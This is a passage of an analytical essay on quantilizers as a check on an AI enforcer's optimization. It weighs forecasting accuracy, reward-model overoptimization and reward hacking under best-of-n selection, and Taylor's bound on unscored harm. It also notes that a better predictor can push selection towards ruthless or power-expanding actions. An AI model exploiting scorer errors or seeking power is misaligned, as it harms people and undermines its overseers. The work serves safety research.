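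The ρ² rule does not hold for every pair of variables, even with maximal correlation in place of ordinary correlation. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any rescaling or relabelling of the two variables can produce. Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover had claimed that this version always holds, in a study of how much side information is worth to an investor. Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013) found a counterexample in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*. A fair coin is tossed, and a report of the result sometimes goes missing, more often for one side than for the other. The squared maximal correlation between toss and report is 0.6, so by Erkip and Cover's claim, a clue about the toss should keep at most 60% of its information when someone uses it to guess the report. Anantharam and colleagues constructed a clue that keeps 61.08%,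 and showed that the correct limit is about 63.15%.

The rule still holds for jointly normal variables, whose maximal correlation is ρ, as the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) notes. But for a fixed base distribution in general, Polyanskiy and Wu give the squared maximal correlation only as a lower bound on the share of divergence that can get through. An operator whose estimator sorts actions into a few grades therefore can't treat ρ² as a guaranteed upper bound. The error is small in the coin example, but it could be much larger if an operator used ordinary correlation for a curved relationship, since two closely dependent variables can have a correlation of zero.

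### Trading accuracy against the quantile and the sample count

The formula lets us compare changes in the estimator's accuracy with changes in the quantile, though the two look very different to an operator. If an enforcer has an excellent estimator (ρ = 0.95) and a lenient quantile of 10%, its average outcome shifts by $0.95 \times 1.76$, or 1.67 standard deviations. An enforcer with a mediocre estimator (ρ = 0.5) needs an intensity of 3.33 to achieve the same shift, which means a quantile of about 0.0011, or the best one in 900 candidates.

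The first enforcer applies 3.3 bits of selection and the second about 9.8. The first is far milder in one important respect, because it makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was among officials, whereas the second can make an action about 900 times as likely. But comparing their quantiles is a badly misleading way to judge how hard each system pushes towards its mandate.

Extra samples are a weak substitute for accuracy. Going from best-of-1,000 to best-of-1,000,000 raises the intensity from 3.24 to 4.86, so a thousand times as much computation makes the shift only 1.5 times as large. Tripling accuracy triples the shift. With 1,000 candidates, raising an enforcer's ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the shift in outcomes from 0.97 to 2.92 standard deviations. Achieving the same increase with ρ still at 0.3 would take more than $10^{21}$ candidates per decision.

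The reason is that the tail of a bell curve thins out very fast. For a quantilizer, the floor on outcome bits implies

$$\text{mean outcome shift} \le \rho\,\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$$

so accuracy counts in full, while the quantile counts only through the square root of a logarithm. If the enforcer keeps a fixed percentage, extra samples count for even less. Going from ten out of 1,000 to an exact 1% adds just 0.02 to the intensity. With the instruction "keep the best ten", on the other hand, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the intensity from 2.65 to about 4.47.

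Unlike the number of samples, accuracy has an upper limit, because ρ can't exceed 1. An operator can triple ρ only if it starts at a third or below. Once an estimator is very good, improving it further adds little to the average shift, and only a stricter quantile or more candidates can add much.

Operators can use the same arithmetic to choose between two ways of holding the twenty-step investigation to 6.64 bits. They can pick from the top 79% at every step, or apply the 1% quantile once to whole plans. If we assume for simplicity that the steps' outcomes are independent and add up to the plan's outcome, the step-by-step method shifts that outcome by 1.60 standard deviations times the accuracy of the step forecasts. The whole-plan method shifts it by 2.67 times the accuracy of the plan forecasts, so it is stronger only if its forecasts are at least 60% as accurate as those for single steps.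 If the accuracy is 0.8 for a step such as a letter and 0.3 for a plan that involves a month of countermoves, the shifts are 1.28 and 0.80, and the step-by-step method is stronger.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

Few published tests of AI forecasting report a value that could stand in for ρ. Many use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, warns that a model can score low without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who answers "5%" every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, close to the perfect score of zero. Such an estimator would be useless to the enforcer because it would give every candidate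 the same score.

If the forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, one can recover the correlation from the Brier score $B$ and the share $p$ of events that happen:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{B}{p(1-p)}$$

ρ is 0.6 when half the events happen and the Brier score is 0.16, but it is zero when 5% happen and the score is 0.0475.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), reports an experiment that measured something close to ρ directly. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which project would raise more. The rank correlation between the best model's predictions and the final results was 0.74, and several other models exceeded 0.60. The correlations for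 the human evaluators, who included experienced managers and three investors with MBA training, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

If those correlations carried over to an enforcer, a 1% quantile would shift outcomes by almost two standard deviations with the best model as its estimator, compared with 0.1 to 1.2 with the people. But the best model's correlation of 0.74 comes from only 30 projects, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.87. It is also the highest result among many models, so luck probably raised it.

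Larger tournaments support the broader claim that AI systems have caught up with skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

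The ForecastBench comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate to newer questions, and it concedes that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the human participants worked through many questions under severe time pressure, while AI developers can now prepare for known types of question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but these points seem fair.

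A more important objection for the enforcer is that forecasters can do well on some ForecastBench questions by staying close to the market price. These questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026 and found that none had beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. The enforcer won't have market prices to rely on for its 1,000 candidate actions.

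### Predicting what an action will cause

Tournament questions usually ask whether something will happen. The enforcer needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action, and AI systems may be worse at predicting that. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts quoted there expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

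Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If officials call the police mostly when the evidence is already strong, police calls will precede many successful closures in past cases. An estimator could correctly learn that closures are likely when officials call the police, but if it scored police calls highly for that reason, it would be wrong about what a call achieves when the evidence is weak. Researchers at the institute study this problem using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

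Field experiments come closer to the enforcer's question, because researchers change something and measure the effect. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy across 276 experiments from the economics literature. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. The results of published experiments may also already be in a model's training data. Csaszar and his co-authors avoided this problem by using projects that began after the models' training ended.

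The ρ in the formula is a correlation across candidate actions within one case, but benchmarks measure success across many unrelated questions. Suppose an estimator correctly predicts that cases against small food companies usually end well and cases against smuggling networks usually don't. Its forecasts across all cases may correlate strongly with the results, even if it can't predict whether a letter or an inspection would work better against a particular company. Within that company's case, ρ would be zero, and so would the outcome shift at any quantile. Operators would have to measure accuracy on alternative actions for the same case, which is difficult because only one of them is ever taken.

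### Accuracy over longer horizons

Forecasts generally become less accurate as the event moves further away. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of forecasts, but some systems have a limit that skill can't overcome. Weather forecasts become no better than chance at about 15 days.

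There is little evidence on how well AI systems forecast over long horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. One forecaster at Mantic, a startup that builds AI forecasting systems, thinks people still have an edge over long horizons.

If predictions are less accurate for more distant results, the enforcer's selection would mainly affect near ones. Suppose the mandate gives equal weight to two independent results, closing the laboratory this month and keeping its scientists from rebuilding it elsewhere within three years. The estimator predicts the first with an accuracy of 0.8 and the second with 0.2, and its score is the sum of two calibrated forecasts. Because the estimator has little information about the distant result, its calibrated forecast of that result is nearly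 the same for every action, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the near one. A 1% quantilizer then shifts the near result by 2.07 standard deviations and the distant one by 0.13, a ratio of 16 to 1. Better short-range prediction alone would make the enforcer much more effective at closing laboratories but would hardly affect whether scientists rebuild them elsewhere.

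## What happens when the predictor errs most on the top-scoring candidates?

So far a single number, ρ, has represented the estimator's accuracy. It is an average over everything officials might do, but the enforcer acts only on the few candidates that score highest. An estimator could have a high ρ because it forecasts letters and inspections well, even if its forecasts for the top-ranked actions are nearly useless. The normal model assumes this cannot happen.

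Best-of-n depends more on those few top-scoring candidates as n grows. Its pick usually comes from roughly the top $1/n$ of the base distribution. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% almost half the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this dependence exactly. Let $Q(u)$ be the mean outcome of actions whose score sits at quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the average outcome of an action that outscores 99% of official actions. The mean outcome of best-of-n is then

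$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Here $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the winning candidate's rank. Gui and colleagues credit the formula to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The formula depends only on ranks, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect.

One more candidate changes the mean outcome by

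$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

A new candidate changes the selection only if it beats the current best. For any level $u$, the chance that the best of the $n$ current candidates lies below $u$ and the new one lies above it is $u^n(1-u)$, which is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. Extra candidates can therefore hurt only if $Q$ turns downward somewhere, and a downturn close to the top matters only when $n$ is large.

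The same curve describes a quantilizer, whose mean outcome is the average of $Q$ over the top fraction $q$. Gui and colleagues use tail excess, the average of $Q$ over some top fraction minus its average over all candidates. They designed it as a warning sign for best-of-n, but it equals a quantilizer's average gain over the officials it imitates, so their measurements also test quantilizers.

### Equal accuracy, different tails

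Suppose an action's score is its outcome plus an independent error, and outcomes have some maximum. A very high score can then come from a very good action or a very large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger, and Gui and colleagues distinguish three cases.

When errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), larger errors become rare at an accelerating rate. A bad action needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high score, and the larger error becomes relatively less likely as the score rises. Nearly every action at the extreme top of the ranking is therefore as good as actions get, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, though slowly.

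Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor for each unit they grow in size. Beyond a certain point, a higher score is no better evidence of quality than a slightly lower one, so the quality of the candidate that best-of-n picks levels off as n grows.

With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 11 is nearly as common as an error of 10. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of how good the action is, and as n grows, the mean outcome of best-of-n falls back to the average of the base distribution.

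For a worked example, suppose an official action succeeds (outcome 1) 20% of the time and otherwise fails (outcome 0), and the error has a standard deviation of 1. If $p$ is the density of the error, the odds that an action with score $s$ will succeed are

$$0.25 \times \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

For Gaussian errors the ratio is $e^{s-1/2}$, which grows without limit. For Laplace errors it is 4.1 at every score above 1. For a common heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it climbs to about 6.9 near a score of 1.6 and then falls back towards 1. Averaging over the top fraction gives a quantilizer's success rate:

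| Quantile | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 51% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 51% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 51% | 30% |

All three estimators have the same accuracy, ρ = 0.37. At a quantile of 10% they perform similarly, with the heavy-tailed one slightly ahead. Tightening the quantile to 0.1% greatly raises the success rate with Gaussian errors, does not improve it with Laplace errors, and halves it with heavy-tailed errors.

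Even if only a small share of the errors is heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected candidates eventually falls back to that of the whole pool as selection gets stricter. Suppose an estimator's errors are Gaussian except in one forecast in 10,000, where a corrupted record can produce a score of almost any size. The corrupted forecasts will dominate the extreme top of the ranking. A pool of a few hundred candidates would probably contain no corrupted forecasts, so nobody would notice the problem.

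### Bad candidates with the largest errors

Even Gaussian errors can reverse the effect of selection if their size depends on the quality of the action. An estimator that has learned from thousands of past inspections will probably forecast another inspection quite well. It has little data on an untried scheme, such as a sham purchase offer to lure the company's suppliers, so its forecast may be far too high or far too low. If untried schemes also tend to fail, the highest scores will go mostly to bad schemes that the estimator overrated by chance.

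Suppose half of all actions are good, and an estimator gives them scores that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It gives the bad half scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimator ranks a good action above a bad one 81% of the time. Among the top 10% of scores, 69% of actions are good. Among the top 1%, only 35% are good, which is worse than picking at random, and among the top 0.1%, about 4% are.

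Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when Gaussian errors differ in size between outcome levels, the level with the largest errors fills the extreme top of the ranking. In a simulation where the worst actions had the largest errors, the mean outcome under best-of-n rose and then clearly fell at four of the six accuracies they tried. At ρ = 0.5, the best number of candidates was only four, and by 512 the mean outcome was below that of a random pick. At ρ = 0.8, the estimator ordered about 83% of candidate pairs correctly, yet the mean outcome still peaked at 32 candidates and then declined. At 0.9 and above, no decline appeared within 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually occur.

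### How often does it happen?

The main simulations cover 162 settings, which combine three distributions of outcomes, six accuracies from 0.5 to 0.95 and nine kinds of error. For each setting, Gui and colleagues generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only when the drop from the peak to 512 candidates was statistically clear, and 69 of the 162 settings showed one. The 54 settings with evenly spread outcomes fit the theory best. Among these, all 24 settings with strongly heavy-tailed errors showed a decline, while none with Gaussian or Laplace errors did.

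Improving the estimator's accuracy lets an operator select from more candidates before selection backfires, but does not stop it from backfiring. With the heaviest tails, increasing ρ from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best number of candidates from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss beyond that number from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

Real reward models did better than the simulations might suggest. Gui and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and to each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored these answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, as they were built to, none produced a clear decline on either benchmark.

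The researchers then showed the reward models the answers without the questions. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, failed on MATH-500. Best-of-n peaked at four candidates, and by 256 the share of correct answers had fallen by about 0.06 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). The tail excess for the top 1% fell from +0.054 to −0.031, so a 1% quantilizer using this reward model would have picked correct answers about five percentage points more often than a random pick when the questions were visible, and about three points less often when they weren't.

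The missing question does not seem to have been the only cause of the decline. When the researchers put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question and kept the usual layout, there was no longer a clear decline. The version that failed had also moved the answer into the user's part of the conversation, and that layout change may have caused much of the decline. Even a new template for case files could have a similar effect on the enforcer's estimator.

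To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers from four language models, with 32 answers per prompt on five kinds of task. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they measured tail excess on the top four of the 32 answers, which is what an enforcer would gain by keeping those four and choosing one at random. It was negative in only six combinations, all of them on a benchmark of short Python programs.

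Some of those six were bad from the start. With the reward models Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 produced correct programs about 17 percentage points less often than a random pick. With Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, the drop was about 8 points, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The wrong programs that scored highest tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation.

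A check of average accuracy would also have caught these cases, since the six reward models ordered pairs of programs correctly only 39% to 54% of the time. Tail excess was slightly better than average accuracy at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help, but the difference was well within the margin of error. It is easy to simulate an estimator that is accurate on average but inaccurate for the top-scoring candidates, but these public data contain no clear example of one. However, 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal a flaw confined to the top 1%.

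### Measuring Q(u) as an audit

An auditor can estimate $Q(u)$ from cases in which the outcomes of many candidates are known. The auditor sorts the candidates in each case by score, averages the outcomes at each rank across cases, and looks for a downturn near the top. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check whether the limit helped. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised correctness by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. The average gain across all 65 combinations was less than one point. An operator could use such an audit when choosing a quantile.

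The audit tests the estimator together with a particular source of candidates. On the Python task, the reward model Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 for programs written by the language model Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for programs written by Claude 3 Haiku. If the enforcer's operators replaced the model that imitates officials, they might learn very little about the new combination from an audit of the old one.

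An audit also provides no information about candidates rarer than those it contains. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change the mean outcome of best-of-n by at most $n\delta$ times the full range of outcomes. The flaw is almost undetectable in the mean outcome until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. For an exact quantilizer, the limit is $\delta/q$ times the range, regardless of the number of candidates. For example, a flaw in the top 0.01% of scores can shift the mean outcome of a 1% quantilizer by at most 1% of the range.

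The enforcer's operators also lack the data to estimate $Q(u)$, since they see the outcome of only one candidate per case. They would need simulated cases, or real ones in which they sometimes deliberately take a lower-ranked action.

### Heavy tails under a limit on bits

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty on KL divergence to keep it close to its original behaviour. They hope the penalty will limit how far the model can exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely at this when the errors are heavy-tailed. If scores under the original behaviour have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

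Suppose the share of official actions that score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy behaves like the officials 99.9% of the time, but one time in 1,000 it picks an action that scores above 10,000, which officials do once in a trillion decisions. This raises the average score by at least 10, or more than eleven standard deviations of the officials' scores. The policy's divergence from the officials' behavior is only about 0.03 bits, because it rarely departs from what they do. The average outcome hardly changes, because nearly every action is still ordinary and the extreme scores are errors.

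A quantilizer can't follow this policy, which makes an action a billion times as likely as before. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* also analyses a selector that keeps only candidates above a rising score threshold, as a quantilizer does when its quantile shrinks. The conclusion is similar to that of Gui and colleagues. As the threshold rises, the mean outcome returns to that of the base distribution if the errors are heavy-tailed, but keeps rising if they are light-tailed and independent of the outcome.

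Kwa and colleagues then tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also ran a targeted search for texts with unusually high scores and found none extreme enough to produce the catastrophic case. They took these results as evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

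Starling 7B-alpha is also one of the two reward models that did worst on the Python programs. The two results come from different texts, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that a well-behaved distribution of scores is poor reassurance. Gui and colleagues tested this and found that the spread of the top scores alone was no better than chance as a warning sign. We can only tell whether high scores go with good outcomes by measuring the outcomes. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the text, but their reassuring theorem assumes they don't.

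### Weak and strong predictors as n grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of how selection goes wrong. It used one reward model, the "gold" model, as the true objective and optimized language models against a separate proxy. As the optimized models diverged further from the initial model, the gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score kept rising. Using a larger language model did not prevent this. Larger models peaked at a similar divergence and ended with a similar gap between the two scores.

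*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the quality of the proxy. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula relates performance to the divergence and to the amount of human-style preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Khalaf and colleagues derive conditions under which the true reward must eventually decline as selection on an imperfect proxy increases. Their procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks.

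*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n can do badly even when the estimator's average error is small. In the paper's worst case, the loss grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times that error. The estimator can be far off on a rare action because that action barely affects the average. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the estimator's root-mean-square error over official actions is 0.01. If officials take an action three times in 10,000, the estimator could still overrate it by 0.58. Best-of-10,000 has a 95% chance of drawing that action. For a 1% quantilizer, the average overrating among the selected actions can't exceed $0.01/\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, however many candidates it draws.

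*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared a strong and a weak reward model. A small language model, OLMo 2 1B, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and another language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With the strong reward model, harmlessness scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85 as the number of candidates and the strictness of selection varied. With the weak one, scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, and best-of-n got worse at large n, up to the maximum of 256.

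Aminian and colleagues also tested a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. With the weak reward model, this rule reduced the decline. The odds rise as $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. When the score ranks candidates correctly, the divergence can't exceed β nats for any number of candidates, so the rule resembles a quantilizer that keeps a fixed percentage of them. The researchers find that softening helps mainly when the reward model is poor, and that plain best-of-n is preferable with a good one. This advice applies only to the measured reward, not to unscored harm.

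The largest declines come from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. To limit the damage, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. When that prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike anything familiar, and their method lowers its score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates, followed by the percentage at 512:

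| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without the reward model worked better than any method that used it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model ranked answers so badly that its top choice out of 512 was almost never correct. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, well-organized but wrong answer among the top few of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

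These results come from a small generator and weak reward models, and they depend on which generator is paired with which reward model. Yu and colleagues report that a small Skywork reward model also led to a decline on GSM8K. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model on GSM8K with a different generator and found no clear decline.

With a poor estimator, additional selection may achieve little because high scores carry little information, as with the Laplace plateau. It may also do harm because whatever produces high scores is associated with bad outcomes, as on BIG-Bench Hard. With a good estimator, the same selection has real effects. So if operators test a 1% quantile with a mediocre estimator and see little change from what officials would do, the trial is a poor guide to what that quantile will do with a better estimator.

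### From answers to actions

The formula for $V(n)$ applies to actions as well as text because it requires only a ranking and an average outcome at each rank. The evidence on how often $Q$ turns downward comes almost entirely from mathematics, code and chat.

Errors and outcomes may both have heavier tails in the real world than in a benchmark. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications and could appear in the errors of future reward models. Such errors seem plausible in enforcement forecasts, because an estimator that is wrong about one link in a supply chain could be wrong about the whole case. But if outcomes are also heavy-tailed, an extreme score may be correct, as when one raid in 1,000 uncovers an entire network. The simulations contain a mild version of this effect. When Gui and colleagues replaced evenly spread outcomes with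 normally distributed ones, which have no maximum, the number of settings with a clear decline fell from 24 to 17. For an enforcer, the result would depend on whether outcomes or errors had the heavier tail, and nobody appears to have measured that for enforcement actions.

Unlike a mathematics problem, which doesn't change when a reward model favours long answers, violators adapt to the enforcer, as the buyers did when they split their orders among shell companies. They have most to gain by defeating the highest-scoring actions, since those are the ones the enforcer takes. Their efforts would therefore lower $Q$ at the very top of the scores, where average accuracy is least likely to reveal the drop. An audit done before they adapted wouldn't show it either.

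## Does an accurate predictor weaken the quantilizer's safety guarantee?

Even if violators never adapt and the estimator's forecasts are correct even for the top-scoring candidates, the enforcer can still do harm that the mandate doesn't count, like the hospital deaths from a power cut. Taylor designed the quantilizer with this kind of harm in mind and proved a limit on it that holds for every estimator. A better predictor therefore leaves the guarantee intact, but it can bring the actual harm much closer to the limit.

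### The 1/q bound

Let $H(a)$ be the unscored harm of action $a$, which is never negative, and let $k$ be the average unscored harm of actions drawn from the base distribution. By the quantilizer's definition, no action has more than $1/q$ times its base probability. (This includes an action exactly on the cut-off. That action and those above it make up at least a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, so the leftover probability can't exceed $D(a)/q$.) Therefore

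$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,H(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,H(a) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}$$

According to MIRI's summary, a 10% quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. If $H$ is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, the bound applies to the probability of a disaster. If one in 100,000 official actions causes a fatal blackout, the probability that a 1% quantilizer's decision causes one is at most 1 in 1,000.

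Accuracy appears nowhere in the proof. The scores determine which actions end up above the cut-off, but the inequality holds whichever actions those are.

The version that samples its candidates has a similar limit, with the ratio of candidates drawn to candidates kept in place of $1/q$.

MIRI also considers the objection that an AI aiming for good results rather than the best ones might build a maximizer to do the work, since a maximizer would surely get a good result. An accurate estimator might well give a high score to handing the food-company case to a maximizer. But if officials would do that only once in ten million decisions, a 1% quantilizer will do it at most once in 100,000.

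### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose a designer knows the officials' average harm $k$ but not which actions cause it. For any selection rule, let $a$ be the action whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, $t$. In the worst case, $a$ causes all the harm, so it must do $k/D(a)$ of harm each time someone takes it. The rule selects $a$ with probability $t\,D(a)$, so the expected harm is $tk$.

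A designer who can tolerate at most $100k$ must therefore keep every factor at or below 100. To get the highest average score within that limit, the designer should give the best-scoring actions the full factor of 100 until their probabilities add up to 1. This happens after the top 1%, so the result is a 1% quantilizer.

Best-of-100 has nearly the same worst case as the quantilizer, because it can make a rare action almost 100 times as likely. But its average score is lower, at 2.51 standard deviations above the officials' average compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

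Rules that always take the same action have much worse guarantees. If officials take an action once in a million decisions and a rule always takes it, the worst case is a million times $k$. Carey points out that this problem affects algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, because they too can always take the same action. If a rule takes an action that officials never take, the worst case has no limit, since the officials' average harm gives no information about that action.

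The theorem is about a designer who knows nothing except $k$. A designer who also knows that district-wide power cuts kill patients can forbid them, and will do better than with a plain quantilizer.

### Moving from far below the limit to near it

The bound doesn't depend on accuracy because it already assumes that selection favours harmful actions as much as it can. In practice, selection may favour them only slightly, or not at all. How much it favours them depends on whether they get high scores.

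For a worked example, suppose one official action in 10,000 is a district-wide power cut, and that power cuts are a typical sample of the 1% of actions with the best outcomes. If score and outcome are jointly normal and the estimator's errors have nothing to do with harm, a 1% quantilizer orders power cuts at these rates:

| Accuracy (ρ) | Power cuts per 10,000 decisions | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
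| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 85 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the operators test the enforcer on 500 cases, using an estimator with an accuracy of 0.3. They have about a 76% chance of seeing no power cuts, in which case they may well conclude that a 1% quantile is mild. If they then install an estimator with an accuracy of 0.95, the next 500 cases will bring three power cuts on average.

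A designer who had relied on the bound would have planned for up to one power cut per 100 decisions from the start, so the new estimator would not surprise them. Only someone who had judged the enforcer's mildness by watching it work with a weaker predictor would miss the extra pressure.

Accuracy can also reduce harm. Sending armed police to the wrong address terrifies a family without stopping any weapons work. A poor estimator will sometimes rank such a raid highly, while a perfect one will rank it near the bottom. Better prediction therefore tends to eliminate harmful blunders and favour ruthless measures that work. Those measures may often include actions that expand the enforcer's own power.

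Low accuracy does not guarantee mild actions either. If an estimator gave its highest scores to whatever sounded most drastic, those scores might be uncorrelated with outcomes and still push the enforcer to the limit of what the safety guarantee allows.

If the designer cares about the guaranteed overall value (the outcome minus the worst-case harm), a better predictor helps. In the earlier example, officials delayed a weapons project by six months on average, and a 1% quantilizer achieved 7.6 months with a predictor accuracy of 0.3 and 10.8 months with 0.9. Suppose that the officials' average unscored harm is as bad as losing 0.02 months of delay. The quantilizer's harm is then at most equivalent to losing two months, which guarantees an overall value of 5.6 months with the weaker predictor and 8.8 with the stronger one. Imitating the officials gives 5.98 months, which is better than quantilizing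 with the weaker predictor but worse than quantilizing with the stronger one.

All these calculations require a value for $k$, which is hard to measure when disasters are rare. If officials have made 3,000 decisions without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that their disaster rate is below about one in 1,000. The corresponding limit for a 1% quantilizer is about one in ten, which is unacceptably high. Lowering the quantilizer's limit to one in 1,000 would require about 300,000 comparable decisions by officials without a disaster. Operators would understandably rather run a trial of the enforcer itself, even though the results would apply to only one estimator.

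### A trustworthy base distribution

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's harm to a multiple of the harm under its base distribution, which may differ from the harm real officials do. For a 1% quantilizer, that multiple is 100. If the model that imitates officials orders dangerous actions ten times as often as they would, the quantilizer could do up to 1,000 times as much harm as they do.

MIRI warns that a quantilizer's behaviour depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. In MIRI's example, an AI system meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by making people die of another illness first. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan only if the base distribution gives it a low probability. More accurate predictions don't protect against the plan, because it would lower cancer rates.

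Circumstances can also change $k$. If violators move their laboratories into hospital basements, a raid that used to be harmless becomes dangerous, whoever orders it. The bound still holds, but it is now a multiple of the new average, which we can't learn from the officials' old record.

### When unscored effects can also be good

Taylor's bound also requires that harm is never negative, so no action may have unscored benefits. Suppose 1% of official actions are raids, each of which does 99 units of unscored harm. The other 99% are letters and visits, each of which does one unit of unscored good by prompting companies to store dangerous materials more safely. The officials' average harm is zero. If the bound held here, a 1% quantilizer's average harm would be at most 100 times zero, which is still zero. But if the raids score best, the quantilizer will choose only raids and do 99 units of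 harm every time.

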